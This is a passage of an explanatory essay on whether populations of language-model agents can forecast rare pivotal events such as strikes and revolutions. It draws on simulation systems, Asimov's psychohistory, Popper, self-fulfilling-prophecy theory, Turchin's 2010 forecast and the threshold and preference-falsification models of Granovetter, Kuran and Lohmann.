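# Can populations of language-model agents forecast rare pivotal social events?

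## What the simulations are and what they would have to predict

A language-model social simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a language model generates what each person says and does. Researchers use these simulations to study how rumours and opinions spread, and companies use them to test products and messages on simulated people. Some builders also offer the output as a forecast of an election, a market or a public reaction. Forecasting revolutions, wars and financial collapses is a separate problem, because a model can describe ordinary life very well and still be useless for predicting the fall of a government.

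A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage continues. It computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) describes what the training text leaves behind as a statistical imprint of how people reason, argue, hesitate and decide. Social simulation relies on that imprint. For example, a model can play a dockworker without being programmed for the role because its training text includes writing by and about dockworkers.

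### A strike in a port town

Suppose a port has 1,000 dockworkers. A union in the capital has called a general strike for Monday, and someone wants to know whether the dockworkers will join.

The modeller begins with 1,000 personas, one for each simulated dockworker. A persona is a text description of the person the model should play, such as a 52-year-old crane operator who lost two months' pay in the last strike, has a daughter at university and distrusts the union's officers. For large populations, a program usually draws the ages, jobs and views from statistics, and a language model turns them into prose. Each persona also gets a memory, which at its simplest is a text file of what has happened to that person so far. A language-model agent consists of a persona, a memory and the program that handles them. The program repeatedly prompts the model for what the person would say or do next,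 and records the answer as that person's action. All or most of the agents normally share one model, called the base model, but each has its own persona and memory.

On Thursday evening in the simulation, the program puts together a prompt for the crane operator. It contains the persona, some entries from the memory, the news that the employer has threatened dismissals, messages from three other agents (two for the strike and one against), and a list of permitted actions, such as posting a message, signing the strike pledge or doing nothing. The base model randomly samples an answer; suppose it is "sign the pledge". The program writes this into the crane operator's memory and adds the signature to the prompts of the agents who work nearby. It repeats these steps for the other agents, then moves the clock to Friday. On Monday it counts the pledges, and the total is, say, 412.

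That complete execution is one run. Because each action is a random draw, a second run may end at 380 or 700, so the modeller will usually want many runs.

An older kind of simulation, the rule-based agent-based model, has the same loop and no language model in it. The modeller writes the decision rule. For the strike it might be:

worker *i* joins on day *t* + 1 if *S*(*t*) / *N* ≥ *θ*(*i*)

where *S*(*t*) is the number already on strike, *N* is 1,000 and *θ*(*i*) is the worker's threshold, the share of others who must act before this worker does. Give the crane operator a threshold of 0.4 and she stays at work until 400 colleagues are out. Her daughter and her lost pay matter only in so far as the modeller has squeezed them into that number. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, give a well-known example from another field,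 a model of pedestrians in which a destination attracts each walker and neighbours repel them, much as forces act on particles.

With a language model, the modeller doesn't have to reduce behaviour to fixed rules, so an agent can respond to a rumour, an insult or an offer that the modeller never thought of. But nobody can read the rule the agent follows. If no strike occurs at the port in the rule-based simulation, the modeller can look up which thresholds prevented it, change them and run the simulation again. With language-model agents, the cause could lie anywhere from the wording of the personas to the training of the base model. Taillandier and colleagues count this opacity among the main obstacles to using such agents in science, along with the problem that nearly identical prompts can produce different answers.

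### From 25 agents to a million

The current wave of work started with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents into Smallville, a small game world with a café, a shop, a school and houses. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description, which the program split at the semicolons and stored as the agent's first memories.

The main technical problem was that an agent's memories soon outgrew what fits in a prompt, so the program had to select which ones to include. It scored every stored memory on recency, importance and relevance, scaled each score to lie between 0 and 1, and added them with equal weight. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program had last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a game week kept about 43 per cent of its recency score. For importance, the base model rated each memory from 1 to 10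 (tidying a room got 2, asking someone out on a date got 8). Relevance measured how close the memory's text was in meaning to the present situation. Two or three times a day, the program also had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and stored those as memories too. The model also used stored memories to write the agents' daily plans.

In the best-known demonstration, Park and colleagues gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another a crush on a third agent. Over two simulated days the invitation spread, and five agents came to the café at the right time. News of one agent's candidacy for mayor spread the same way. The researchers note that describing agents as "doing" things is shorthand. They tested whether the agents' behavior was believable, not whether it could predict real events. They could not have tested prediction, because Smallville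 is fictional and has no real outcomes to compare with the simulation.

Later simulations were larger. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the social media platforms X and Reddit with up to a million agents. A recommendation system picks the posts each agent sees, and each agent chooses from up to 21 actions, including following, reposting and doing nothing. The largest run had 196 core agents, modelled on real users with many followers, and a million ordinary agents with invented profiles. All used the same small base model, and the run took up to a week on 24 graphics processors.

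A large simulated population can contain rather little simulated thinking. The million-agent run had 60 steps of three simulated minutes each, and an ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of becoming active in each step. The average ordinary agent was therefore active 0.6 times in three simulated hours, and if the draws were independent, about 55 per cent never acted. AgentTorch, another system that Yang and colleagues list, reached 8.4 million agents by querying the model about types of people, such as an age group, instead of about each person.

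### Who offers forecasts

Three members of the Smallville team, Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, later founded the company Simile, according to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry. Simile interviews real people at length and builds from each interview a digital twin, an agent meant to answer as that person would. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. By then, the pharmacy chain CVS had used 400,000 of the twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people on earth.

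Its rival Aaru assembles thousands of agents whose ages, incomes and postcodes match those of a real population, and draws on records such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru has raised roughly $88 million and has a headline valuation of $1 billion, though the blended valuation is lower because some investors bought in at a lower price. Aaru sells election forecasts as well as market research.

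MiroFish is an open-source program that runs on the OASIS engine under the slogan "Predicting Anything", and its users pay only for the computing. On 21 November 2026 it had about 86,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Star History's *666ghj/MiroFish* (2026). A star is a user's bookmark, so the count measures interest more than use. The user uploads a text about the situation and types a question. The program then extracts people and organisations from the text, writes personas for them, lets them interact and produces a "prediction report". The project promises thousands of agents in its description, which the software index ecosyste.ms reproduces. In a trial at the advertising group WPP, described in its *MiroFish*, the tester wanted 100 agents and got around 25, because the program sets the number from the names it finds in the uploaded text.

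### Four things a simulation can get right

A rare pivotal event is one that is unlikely in any given year and changes a society's later course. Elections are often pivotal, but they are held on schedule and provide many comparable cases. A freak snowfall may be rare but change nothing. A general strike that spreads from port to port and brings down the government is both rare and pivotal, unlike a one-day strike in one port, which is not very rare and doesn't change the society's course.

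Rarity also makes forecasts hard to check. If an event has a probability of 1 per cent a year, a program that always answers "no" will be right in about 99 years out of 100. Even a century of observation may not distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent, because at the higher rate a century will still contain one event or none about a fifth of the time.

A company that reports its simulation is accurate may mean any of four things, and the port example shows how much they differ.

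Matching the average is the most modest goal. If 40 per cent of the real dockworkers intend to strike and 40 per cent of the agents do, the simulation has the average right, which may be all an employer needs to plan Monday's shifts. But an average can be right because errors cancel. Yang and colleagues compared how 198 real posts spread on X with simulated versions. They found no clear bias on average in the number of users reached, but warn that an overestimate for one post can offset an underestimate for another.

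Suppose each worker rates his or her willingness to strike from 0 to 10. In one port everybody answers 5, and in another half answer 0 and half answer 10. The averages are the same, but the second port has 500 people ready to walk out and the first has none. To tell the two apart, a simulation must match the whole distribution, including its variance and its tail. The variance measures how widely the answers spread around the average, and is 0 in the first port and 25 in the second. The tail is the few people at the far end who would strike alone. The way modellers generate personas can make the distribution wrong before the simulation even runs. OASIS draws age, personality and profession independently, so it can have the right share of young people and of crane operators but the wrong number of young crane operators.

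A simulation can get the distribution of answers right and still be wrong about individuals. If it swapped the answers of the crane operator and an apprentice, every chart of the port would stay the same, but it would be wrong about both of them. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told an audience that the company had tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, the long-time head of the US central bank, and could not do so accurately even with decades of their public statements. "There's just so much variance," he said. When a simulation covers only one person, there are no other errors to offset a mistake. Among nearly two million voters, mistakes about individuals can largely cancel as long as they do not all lean the same way, so Koh's account is consistent with the company's report of a close forecast of vote totals in New York.

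Even if every agent matched its dockworker as of Thursday, the strike would still depend on things that no interview contains, such as whether the employer sacks a popular foreman on Friday or who happens to be at the gate on Monday morning. New people may also get involved, such as an organiser who arrives from the capital on Saturday, and the simulation would have no persona for them. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) notes that existing simulations of online events fix their participants at the start, while real accounts appear, vanish and return, so a simulation also has to predict who takes part.

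A forecaster of such an event should give a calibrated probability, meaning that about one in ten of the events it gives 10 per cent happen. If the port strikes in 100 simulation runs out of 1,000, that 10 per cent measures only how often the random draws lead this particular model port to strike. It doesn't account for the personas being wrong, or for a base model that makes everybody a little too cautious. Such a fault affects all 1,000 runs, so running 1,000 more will only make the wrong number more precise.

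The abilities also do not build on one another. Someone who knows only that ports like this one joined one in ten past general strikes can put the chance of its joining the next one at 10 per cent and be well calibrated, without knowing anything about individual dockworkers. That figure is the base rate, and a simulation has to forecast more accurately than the base rate for its personas to be worth using in forecasting.

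### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular date, so a record of many forecasts can be checked for accuracy. An example is "There is a 10 per cent chance that the port will join the strike by midnight on Monday." A scenario describes something that could happen, such as the apprentices walking out if the employer sacks the foreman and the crane operators following them, without a claim about how likely it is. This scenario may be very useful to the employer, who might decide to keep the foreman, and it would not be wrong if nobody then went on strike.

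Gao and colleagues list describing, explaining, predicting and exploring hypothetical cases as separate jobs for a simulation, and note that earlier methods could not do all of them at once. *SocietyBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of real social events, distinguishes generating a plausible society from predicting how an actual event will unfold. Taillandier and colleagues see practical value for language-model agents in interactive simulations and training games, where users need a believable partner, but are much more doubtful about using them for prediction.

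The sellers distinguish less strictly between scenarios and predictions. MiroFish is described as a prediction engine and, a few lines later, as a rehearsal laboratory for decision-makers, which is the language of scenarios. One of its two demonstrations predicts the lost ending of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel.

A detailed report from a single run is a scenario, whatever its title, and the detail makes it less likely to be correct as a forecast. Suppose the report describes ten steps from the foreman's sacking to the government's fall, and each step is 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened. The whole chain then has a probability of about 11 per cent.

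## Psychohistory and the arguments against predicting history

A forecast that depends on ten particular steps is fragile. A forecaster can avoid this by ignoring the steps and predicting how a large population will behave, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. Isaac Asimov built a fictional science on this idea in magazine stories that began in May 1942 and later became the *Foundation* novels. In them a mathematician, Hari Seldon, works out that a galactic empire will collapse and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow. With his method, psychohistory, he can't predict what any one person will do, but he can predict the probable course of whole civilisations over centuries. He uses it to found a settlement, the Foundation, whose growth should shorten that period to a thousand years.

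In a 1976 interview, published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), Asimov traced psychohistory to the physical chemistry he was studying when he came up with the idea. Each molecule of a gas moves erratically, yet the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. He thought societies might be just as predictable in a galactic empire with "quintillions" of people. According to *The physical modelling of society*, nineteenth-century work on social statistics had earlier given the founders of statistical physics the confidence to treat molecules in bulk.

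In Asimov's stories, psychohistory needs a huge population that is unaware of the analysis, "in order that its reactions be truly random" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Psychohistory*). So Seldon keeps his calculations from the people they describe.

Seldon's plan works until the 1945 story "The Mule". The Mule is a mutant who can sense and change other people's emotions, and he conquers planets by turning his enemies into devoted followers. The Foundation's leaders gather to hear the recording Seldon made for this crisis, but it describes a civil war that never broke out, and the Foundation falls. The characters later work out that Seldon had assumed technology would not change fundamentally and people would keep reacting to events as they always had. The Mule had changed how people react. Asimov rescues the plan with a hidden Second Foundation, whose members use mental powers of their own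 to push history back on course, and from then on the plan depends on people steering it.

Asimov presented this as a premise for his fiction, not as a theory of real history. When asked in the interview whether he thought the laws of history were as inexorable as those of physics, he said he wanted them to be for this story and could easily write another in which they were not.

### Large numbers and shared influences

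The gas laws work because molecules move almost independently of one another. A short calculation shows how much this independence matters.

Suppose that each of *N* people answers yes (1) or no (0). Let *s* be the standard deviation of one person's answer, and *r* the correlation between any two people: 0 if one person's answer tells us nothing about another's, 1 if everybody answers alike. The variance of the average answer is then

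*s*² [(1 − *r*) / *N* + *r*]

The formula comes from the variance of the total. Each of the *N* people contributes *s*², and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes *rs*². Dividing the sum by *N*² gives the variance of the average. As *N* grows, the term divided by *N* shrinks towards zero, but the final *r* does not change.

If people are evenly split between yes and no, *s* is 0.5. The standard deviation of the average, which is the square root of the variance, is as follows.

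| Population | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the port) | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 (Asimov's empire) | 0.0000000005 | 0.050 |

When people answer independently, the average of a million answers has an uncertainty of a twentieth of a percentage point. A correlation of 0.01 between their answers raises that to five percentage points, the same as for 100 independent answers. Increasing the population from that of a port to that of a galaxy hardly reduces it.

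A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing people in pairs. It arises, for example, if a piece of news moves everybody's chance of saying yes from 50 per cent to either 45 or 55 per cent, and nobody knows beforehand which. People in real populations share newspapers, prices, employers and weather, so their correlation is unlikely to be lower than this on any question that matters politically.

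A crowd with shared influences can still be predictable. Once the forecaster knows which way the news went, the remaining differences between people cancel out and the forecast is precise again, but someone still has to predict the news. Language-model agents also share an influence that real people don't, their common base model, and any bias in it remains even with a million agents.

The calculation gives everybody equal weight, an assumption the Mule violates. If one person's choice settles a tenth of the outcome, that person alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, however many other people there are. One person may matter far more when people join only after enough others have joined. *How Asimov was right and wrong about social prediction*, an essay on modern research into collective behaviour, argues that predictability depends mainly on the kind of social phenomenon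 and only secondarily on the size of the population.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Even if the crowd did behave like a gas, an argument against predicting history by Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, would still apply. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the belief that history follows laws of destiny, he argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Since nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, he concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

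Hardly anyone would dispute Popper's claim that the growth of knowledge influences history, since the twentieth century would have gone very differently without nuclear weapons. His claim that we cannot scientifically predict that growth needs a defence, and he gave a logical one. If a scientist tries to state on Monday a result that she will first reach on Friday, she has to do Friday's work by Monday. She then already knows the result on Monday, so she hasn't predicted it. Popper held that the same applies to a calculating machine, and to a society of scientists and machines that exchange results.

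Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, took up the point in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre calls such an invention a radical conceptual innovation because it requires a concept that nobody had before. Anyone who could describe the invention in a forecast would already have that concept.

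The word "radical" matters because people can predict some discoveries. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described the properties of an undiscovered element, and four years later a chemist found gallium, which matched his description. Mendeleev could do this because he already had the concept of an element, and his periodic table had a gap where one was missing. People can also predict that discoveries will come without knowing what they will be, as when an investor expects a certain number of new drugs a year. Many pivotal events, such as palace coups, require no new idea at all.

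Popper's conclusion is therefore narrower than it first sounds, as he acknowledged. He accepted that an economist may test a theory by predicting what will follow under stated conditions, but he rejected unconditional prophecy about where history is going. He argued elsewhere that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system, unlike human societies, is isolated and repeats itself.

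The wheel example also applies to simulations. If agents can invent something new, an agent in one run might describe a device nobody has thought of. Once the modeller reads the log and learns about the device, the run has produced the invention rather than predicted it, and later history will include people who have read about it.

MacIntyre gives three further reasons why human affairs are hard to predict, and they may matter more for strikes and revolutions than new concepts do. A person who hasn't made up her mind can't predict her own decision, and other people's plans depend on it. People in conflict try to foresee each other's moves and have good reason to mislead anyone watching, including social scientists. Trivial accidents also have large effects, as when William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

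MacIntyre accepted that some things about people are predictable. They keep to timetables, and statisticians know that more people catch colds in winter, even without knowing why. His complaint was that social scientists keep their best generalisations despite accepting counterexamples to them. One of his examples is the sociologist James Davies's thesis that revolutions occur when a period of rising expectations gives way to a setback. Some setbacks of this kind have not led to revolution, and nobody can state exactly when the rule applies. This would be a serious defect in a law of nature, but it matters less to a forecaster, who can use a rule that holds in three cases out of ten as long as they know how often it holds.

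### Forecasts that people read

Seldon had to keep his predictions secret because a prediction can change the event it predicts, which is a problem outside Asimov's fiction too. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, gave the problem its best-known form in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He imagined a solvent bank, the Last National, in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the idea, quotes Merton's definition, in which a false belief evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents brought about the prophecy by trying to escape it.

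A prediction can also change people's behaviour in ways that make it false. In a 1936 essay, Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly because of it, and their unions slowed the impoverishment that Marx had foreseen. A forecast of revolution is especially vulnerable to this, because if a government believes the forecast, it may arrest the organisers or lower the price of bread.

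In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change what people did and so make itself invalid (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in an article on election forecasts the same year. They accepted that a published forecast changes the result, and asked whether some forecast might still come true after people had reacted to it.

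Consider an election between Anna and Ben in which Anna would win 60 per cent if nobody published a forecast. When voters read that she is ahead, some of her supporters stay at home. Say that every percentage point the forecast gives her above 50 costs her a quarter of a point:

result = 60 − 0.25 × (forecast − 50)

A pollster who publishes the private figure of 60 will be wrong, because Anna then gets 57.5. If he publishes 58, she drops two points from 60 to 58, so the forecast is correct even though it changed the result. Mathematicians call 58 a fixed point because publishing a forecast of 58 leads to a result of 58.

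Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such value always exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph of the result against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 100, the curve starts at or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends at or below it. Because the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The theorem applies only if people's reactions to the forecast are "without gaps". Suppose a small party tells its members to switch to Ben whenever the published forecast gives Anna 55 per cent or more, and that this takes her from 60 to 50. Every forecast below 55 produces 60, and every forecast of 55 or more produces 50, so no published number can be right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem hardly ever applies, because smooth reactions are so unlike real social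 life. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds the same problem in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, even where a fixed point exists, finding it requires knowing how people react to the forecast, including how many of them believe it. If only half of Anna's wavering supporters take the pollster seriously, the right number to publish rises from 58 to about 58.9. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a crowded road, from people who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Among people who copy others, any forecast that everyone believes can come true. Dockworkers deciding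 whether to strike are probably more like the depositors, so a trusted newspaper that predicted a full walkout might well cause one.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) largely settles the mathematical question. It proves that a forecaster can learn from experience to make calibrated predictions even when those predictions shape the outcomes and people's reactions to them change abruptly. The forecaster may choose the published number partly at random. In Anna's election, he could publish a figure just under 55 half the time and just over 55 the other half. She would then get 60 in half of the elections and 50 in the rest, so her average result of 55 would match the average forecast. But the forecaster needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes to learn from, and nobody has a long series of comparable revolutions.

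Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a bank's chance of a run is 10 per cent plus 0.8 times the published probability. A forecaster who always publishes 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, since the chance is then 10 + 40 = 50 per cent, but his forecast is no more informative than a coin toss. If he publishes zero, the chance drops to 10 per cent. His forecast is then ten points too low, but his average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.10. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy typically does best with a prediction that is not a fixed point. So a good accuracy score may partly reflect the forecaster's influence on events.

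Keeping a forecast private prevents the public from reacting to it, but whoever ordered it may still react. An employer who reads in a confidential report that dockworkers will strike may settle before they do. A simulation could account for some of these reactions. The modeller could include the forecast in the news that the agents read, then adjust it and rerun the simulation until the forecast matched the result. That forecast would be right only if the agents responded to forecasts as real dockworkers do.

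Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in making a correct private forecast, meaning one that is not published. This seems right for most of the events discussed here. Reliable private forecasts of revolutions, for example, would solve nearly all of the problem of predicting them.

### How far ahead, and in how much detail

Seldon's kind of forecast is certain in practice, reaches centuries ahead and is detailed enough to identify the crisis. Popper and MacIntyre give good reasons to think that nobody will ever make one for a real society. Their arguments have much less force against a forecast such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that the port will join the strike by Monday". Little will be invented in so short a time, and most of the people who will decide the matter are already in the port. An accident, such as the foreman being sacked or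 a horse stumbling, could still change the outcome, but a probability allows for that.

Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. Suppose that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of something that breaks a model's assumptions, such as a new technology, a new movement or an exceptional individual like Asimov's Mule. The model has a 90 per cent chance of still applying after one year, about 35 per cent after ten years and about 4 per cent after thirty. The 10 per cent is invented, and a forecaster can't look up the real figure. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster has to make less specific claims, such as that unrest will become more common over a decade, without naming the year or the cause.

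### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who came to history from population ecology, made a forecast of this modest kind. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next ten years. This is probably the nearest thing to a real psychohistorical prediction. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked its outcome in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*.

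Turchin relied on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed to explain revolutions in early modern states. The theory separates slow pressures from sudden triggers, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Pressure builds up when ordinary people become poorer relative to the economy, when too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and when the state runs into debt and loses trust. Turchin and Korotayev regard particular triggers as difficult or perhaps impossible to predict. The forecast concerns the pressure, which they measure with a Political Stress Indicator:

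stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential is the inverse of the relative wage (a worker's wage divided by GDP per head), multiplied by the share of people living in cities and the share aged 20 to 29. Elite mobilisation potential rises with the number of elite members per government post and falls as their average income rises relative to GDP per head. State fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Low wages affect both mass and elite mobilisation potential, because in the model they leave more income for the elite, which draws more people into it.

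Because the three parts are multiplied together, a 26 per cent rise in each doubles the stress. The formula also implies, oddly, that the stress would be zero if everybody trusted the government, no matter how poor the people were or how crowded the elite was.

To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations and riots of about 100 people or more, using an archive that records such events by country. In the United States, both had peaked in the late 1960s and then stayed low until 2010. After 2010 they rose roughly tenfold, and Britain followed the same pattern. The protests were milder than before. In America, peaceful demonstrations were about five times as frequent as riots, which had dominated in the 1960s. The data end in 2018, so the rise came before the pandemic and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

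This forecast was a real success because unrest in the West had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and extending that trend would have predicted the wrong direction. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) counts it as a successful forecast and applies the theory to Japan up to 2050.

It is unclear how strongly this result supports the model. Turchin had also described a separate 50-year rhythm in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He and Korotayev left it out of the model, but they note that it was due to peak again around 2020, so someone could have made the same forecast from that rhythm alone, without a theory of elites. The letter came out in 2010, but Turchin published the details of the American model in 2013, and the British model dates from 2017, when most of the decade was over. Protest also rose after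 2010 in France, Italy and Spain, for which no full model existed. The theory may be right about all five countries, or they may have shared an influence, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones. If they did, the five increases amount to little more than one observation. Turchin and Korotayev concede that cases in the modern world are not truly independent.

When the journalist Laura Spinney reported on Turchin's field for *Nature* in 2012, she found most academic historians deeply sceptical, because they see too much chance and individual character in history for general laws to capture. Turchin and Korotayev answer with a list of about twenty past crises that fit the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, since he had used the same data to build the theory, but say that most later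 tests used new data. However, because the list consists almost entirely of crises, forecasters can't use it to estimate how often stress rose without a crisis following, and they need that number to turn a high stress reading into a probability.

The archive that Turchin and Korotayev used also records purges, major government crises and revolutions. They left these out because in mature Western democracies such events are absent or too rare to show a trend. Their result therefore concerns how often people protest and gives no probability that a government will fall.

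## How a few people can decide an event

A protest that ends with a broken window and one that brings down a government may have begun with almost identical crowds. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square to show how this can happen. Each person, like the dockworkers, has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number.

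The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and with two people rioting, so does the person with threshold 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the original riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one "demented troublemaker", although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

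The rule behind the example is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd rioting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60 per cent of people are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that the share of people with thresholds of *r* or less equals the share already rioting. A forecaster needs to know the whole of *F*, especially its lower end, because a gap there stops the riot before it reaches people with higher thresholds.

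Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. He fixed the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100. A poll could hardly show which side of the jump a crowd is on, because even if 1,000 people reported their thresholds honestly and exactly, the estimated standard deviation would be uncertain by about half a point either way, too much to distinguish 12.0 from 12.4.

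Real crowds are messier, which can either stop a riot from spreading or help it spread. When Granovetter ran computer simulations in which friends counted for more than strangers, the riot of 100 most often shrank to a single rioter, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to gaps, and so more predictable. If each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 10 per cent chance, every minute, of joining a lone rioter anyway, one of them will probably do so within four minutes, and then everybody else follows. So part of the extreme sensitivity comes from treating thresholds as exact.

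### Preferences that people hide

Granovetter knew the thresholds because he had chosen them himself. Under a dictatorship, people have good reason to hide theirs, and the economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this. In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, people who dislike their government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification.

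Each person in his model weighs two things. Backing a side brings rewards that grow with the number of its supporters, and pretending costs a person integrity, more so the further the pretence is from the truth. Let *x* be someone's private wish for change, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of the public that he or she expects to side with the opposition. Kuran leaves the exact shape of the rewards and costs open. In the simplest case, where both grow in a straight line and count equally, a person opposes the government openly when

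*x* + *S* > 1

Someone whose private wish for change is 0.8 therefore waits until the opposition passes 20 per cent. If everyone in the country is at 0.8, nobody admits to wanting change even though they all do. Everyone will then join the opposition after any event that persuades them that a quarter of the country openly opposes the government, even if it doesn't.

Kuran collected evidence that major revolutions surprised the people best placed to see them coming. In Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin said that his generation would not live to see the great upheaval in Russia. The Tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it.

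These cases show that well-informed people can fail to foresee a revolution. We can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because Kuran deliberately left out regime changes that were slow or expected.

His article came out in April 1989, and events in East Germany tested it within months. The country had seen no mass demonstrations since June 1953, when the state violently put down a revolt of 500,000 people. Lohmann (1997) reports in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and three days later the Berlin Wall opened. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) write in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that nobody organised the huge gathering of 9 October and that the government made no attempt to break it up.

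Few people outside had expected it either. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, includes a 1989 poll in which 6 per cent of West Germans said they definitely expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future, and 17 per cent said probably. Those figures were up from 2 and 5 per cent in 1983.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argued that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about how ready they were to revolt. Communist governments did run confidential opinion polls, and those since declassified show that faith in communism fell steeply after 1985. Party leaders who read the polls could see that people were unhappier on average, but could not tell from them how many would march once 10,000 others had.

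Asking people afterwards is not much help. Opp and colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers at the end of 1990, and a large share said they had believed their own participation mattered. Lohmann replied that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubted that they would have answered the same way after a failure. Language models trained on writing about 1989 have a similar problem, because most of it was written after the outcome was known.

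Lohmann adds a difficulty that even honest answers would not remove. In her example, three people out of ten must take part for a revolt to succeed. Success is worth 1 to everybody, and each person has a private cost of taking part, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. People join if the chance that their joining will decide the outcome is greater than their cost. That chance depends on what the others do, and three patterns of behaviour are self-consistent: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, or each person joins with a probability of about 28 per cent.

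The revolt's chance of success is then zero, about 0.5 per cent, or about 57 per cent. The ten people want the same things and stand to lose the same things in all three cases. Only their expectations of one another change. A forecaster would need to know those expectations too, and a single television broadcast can change them overnight.

### The same songs, different hits

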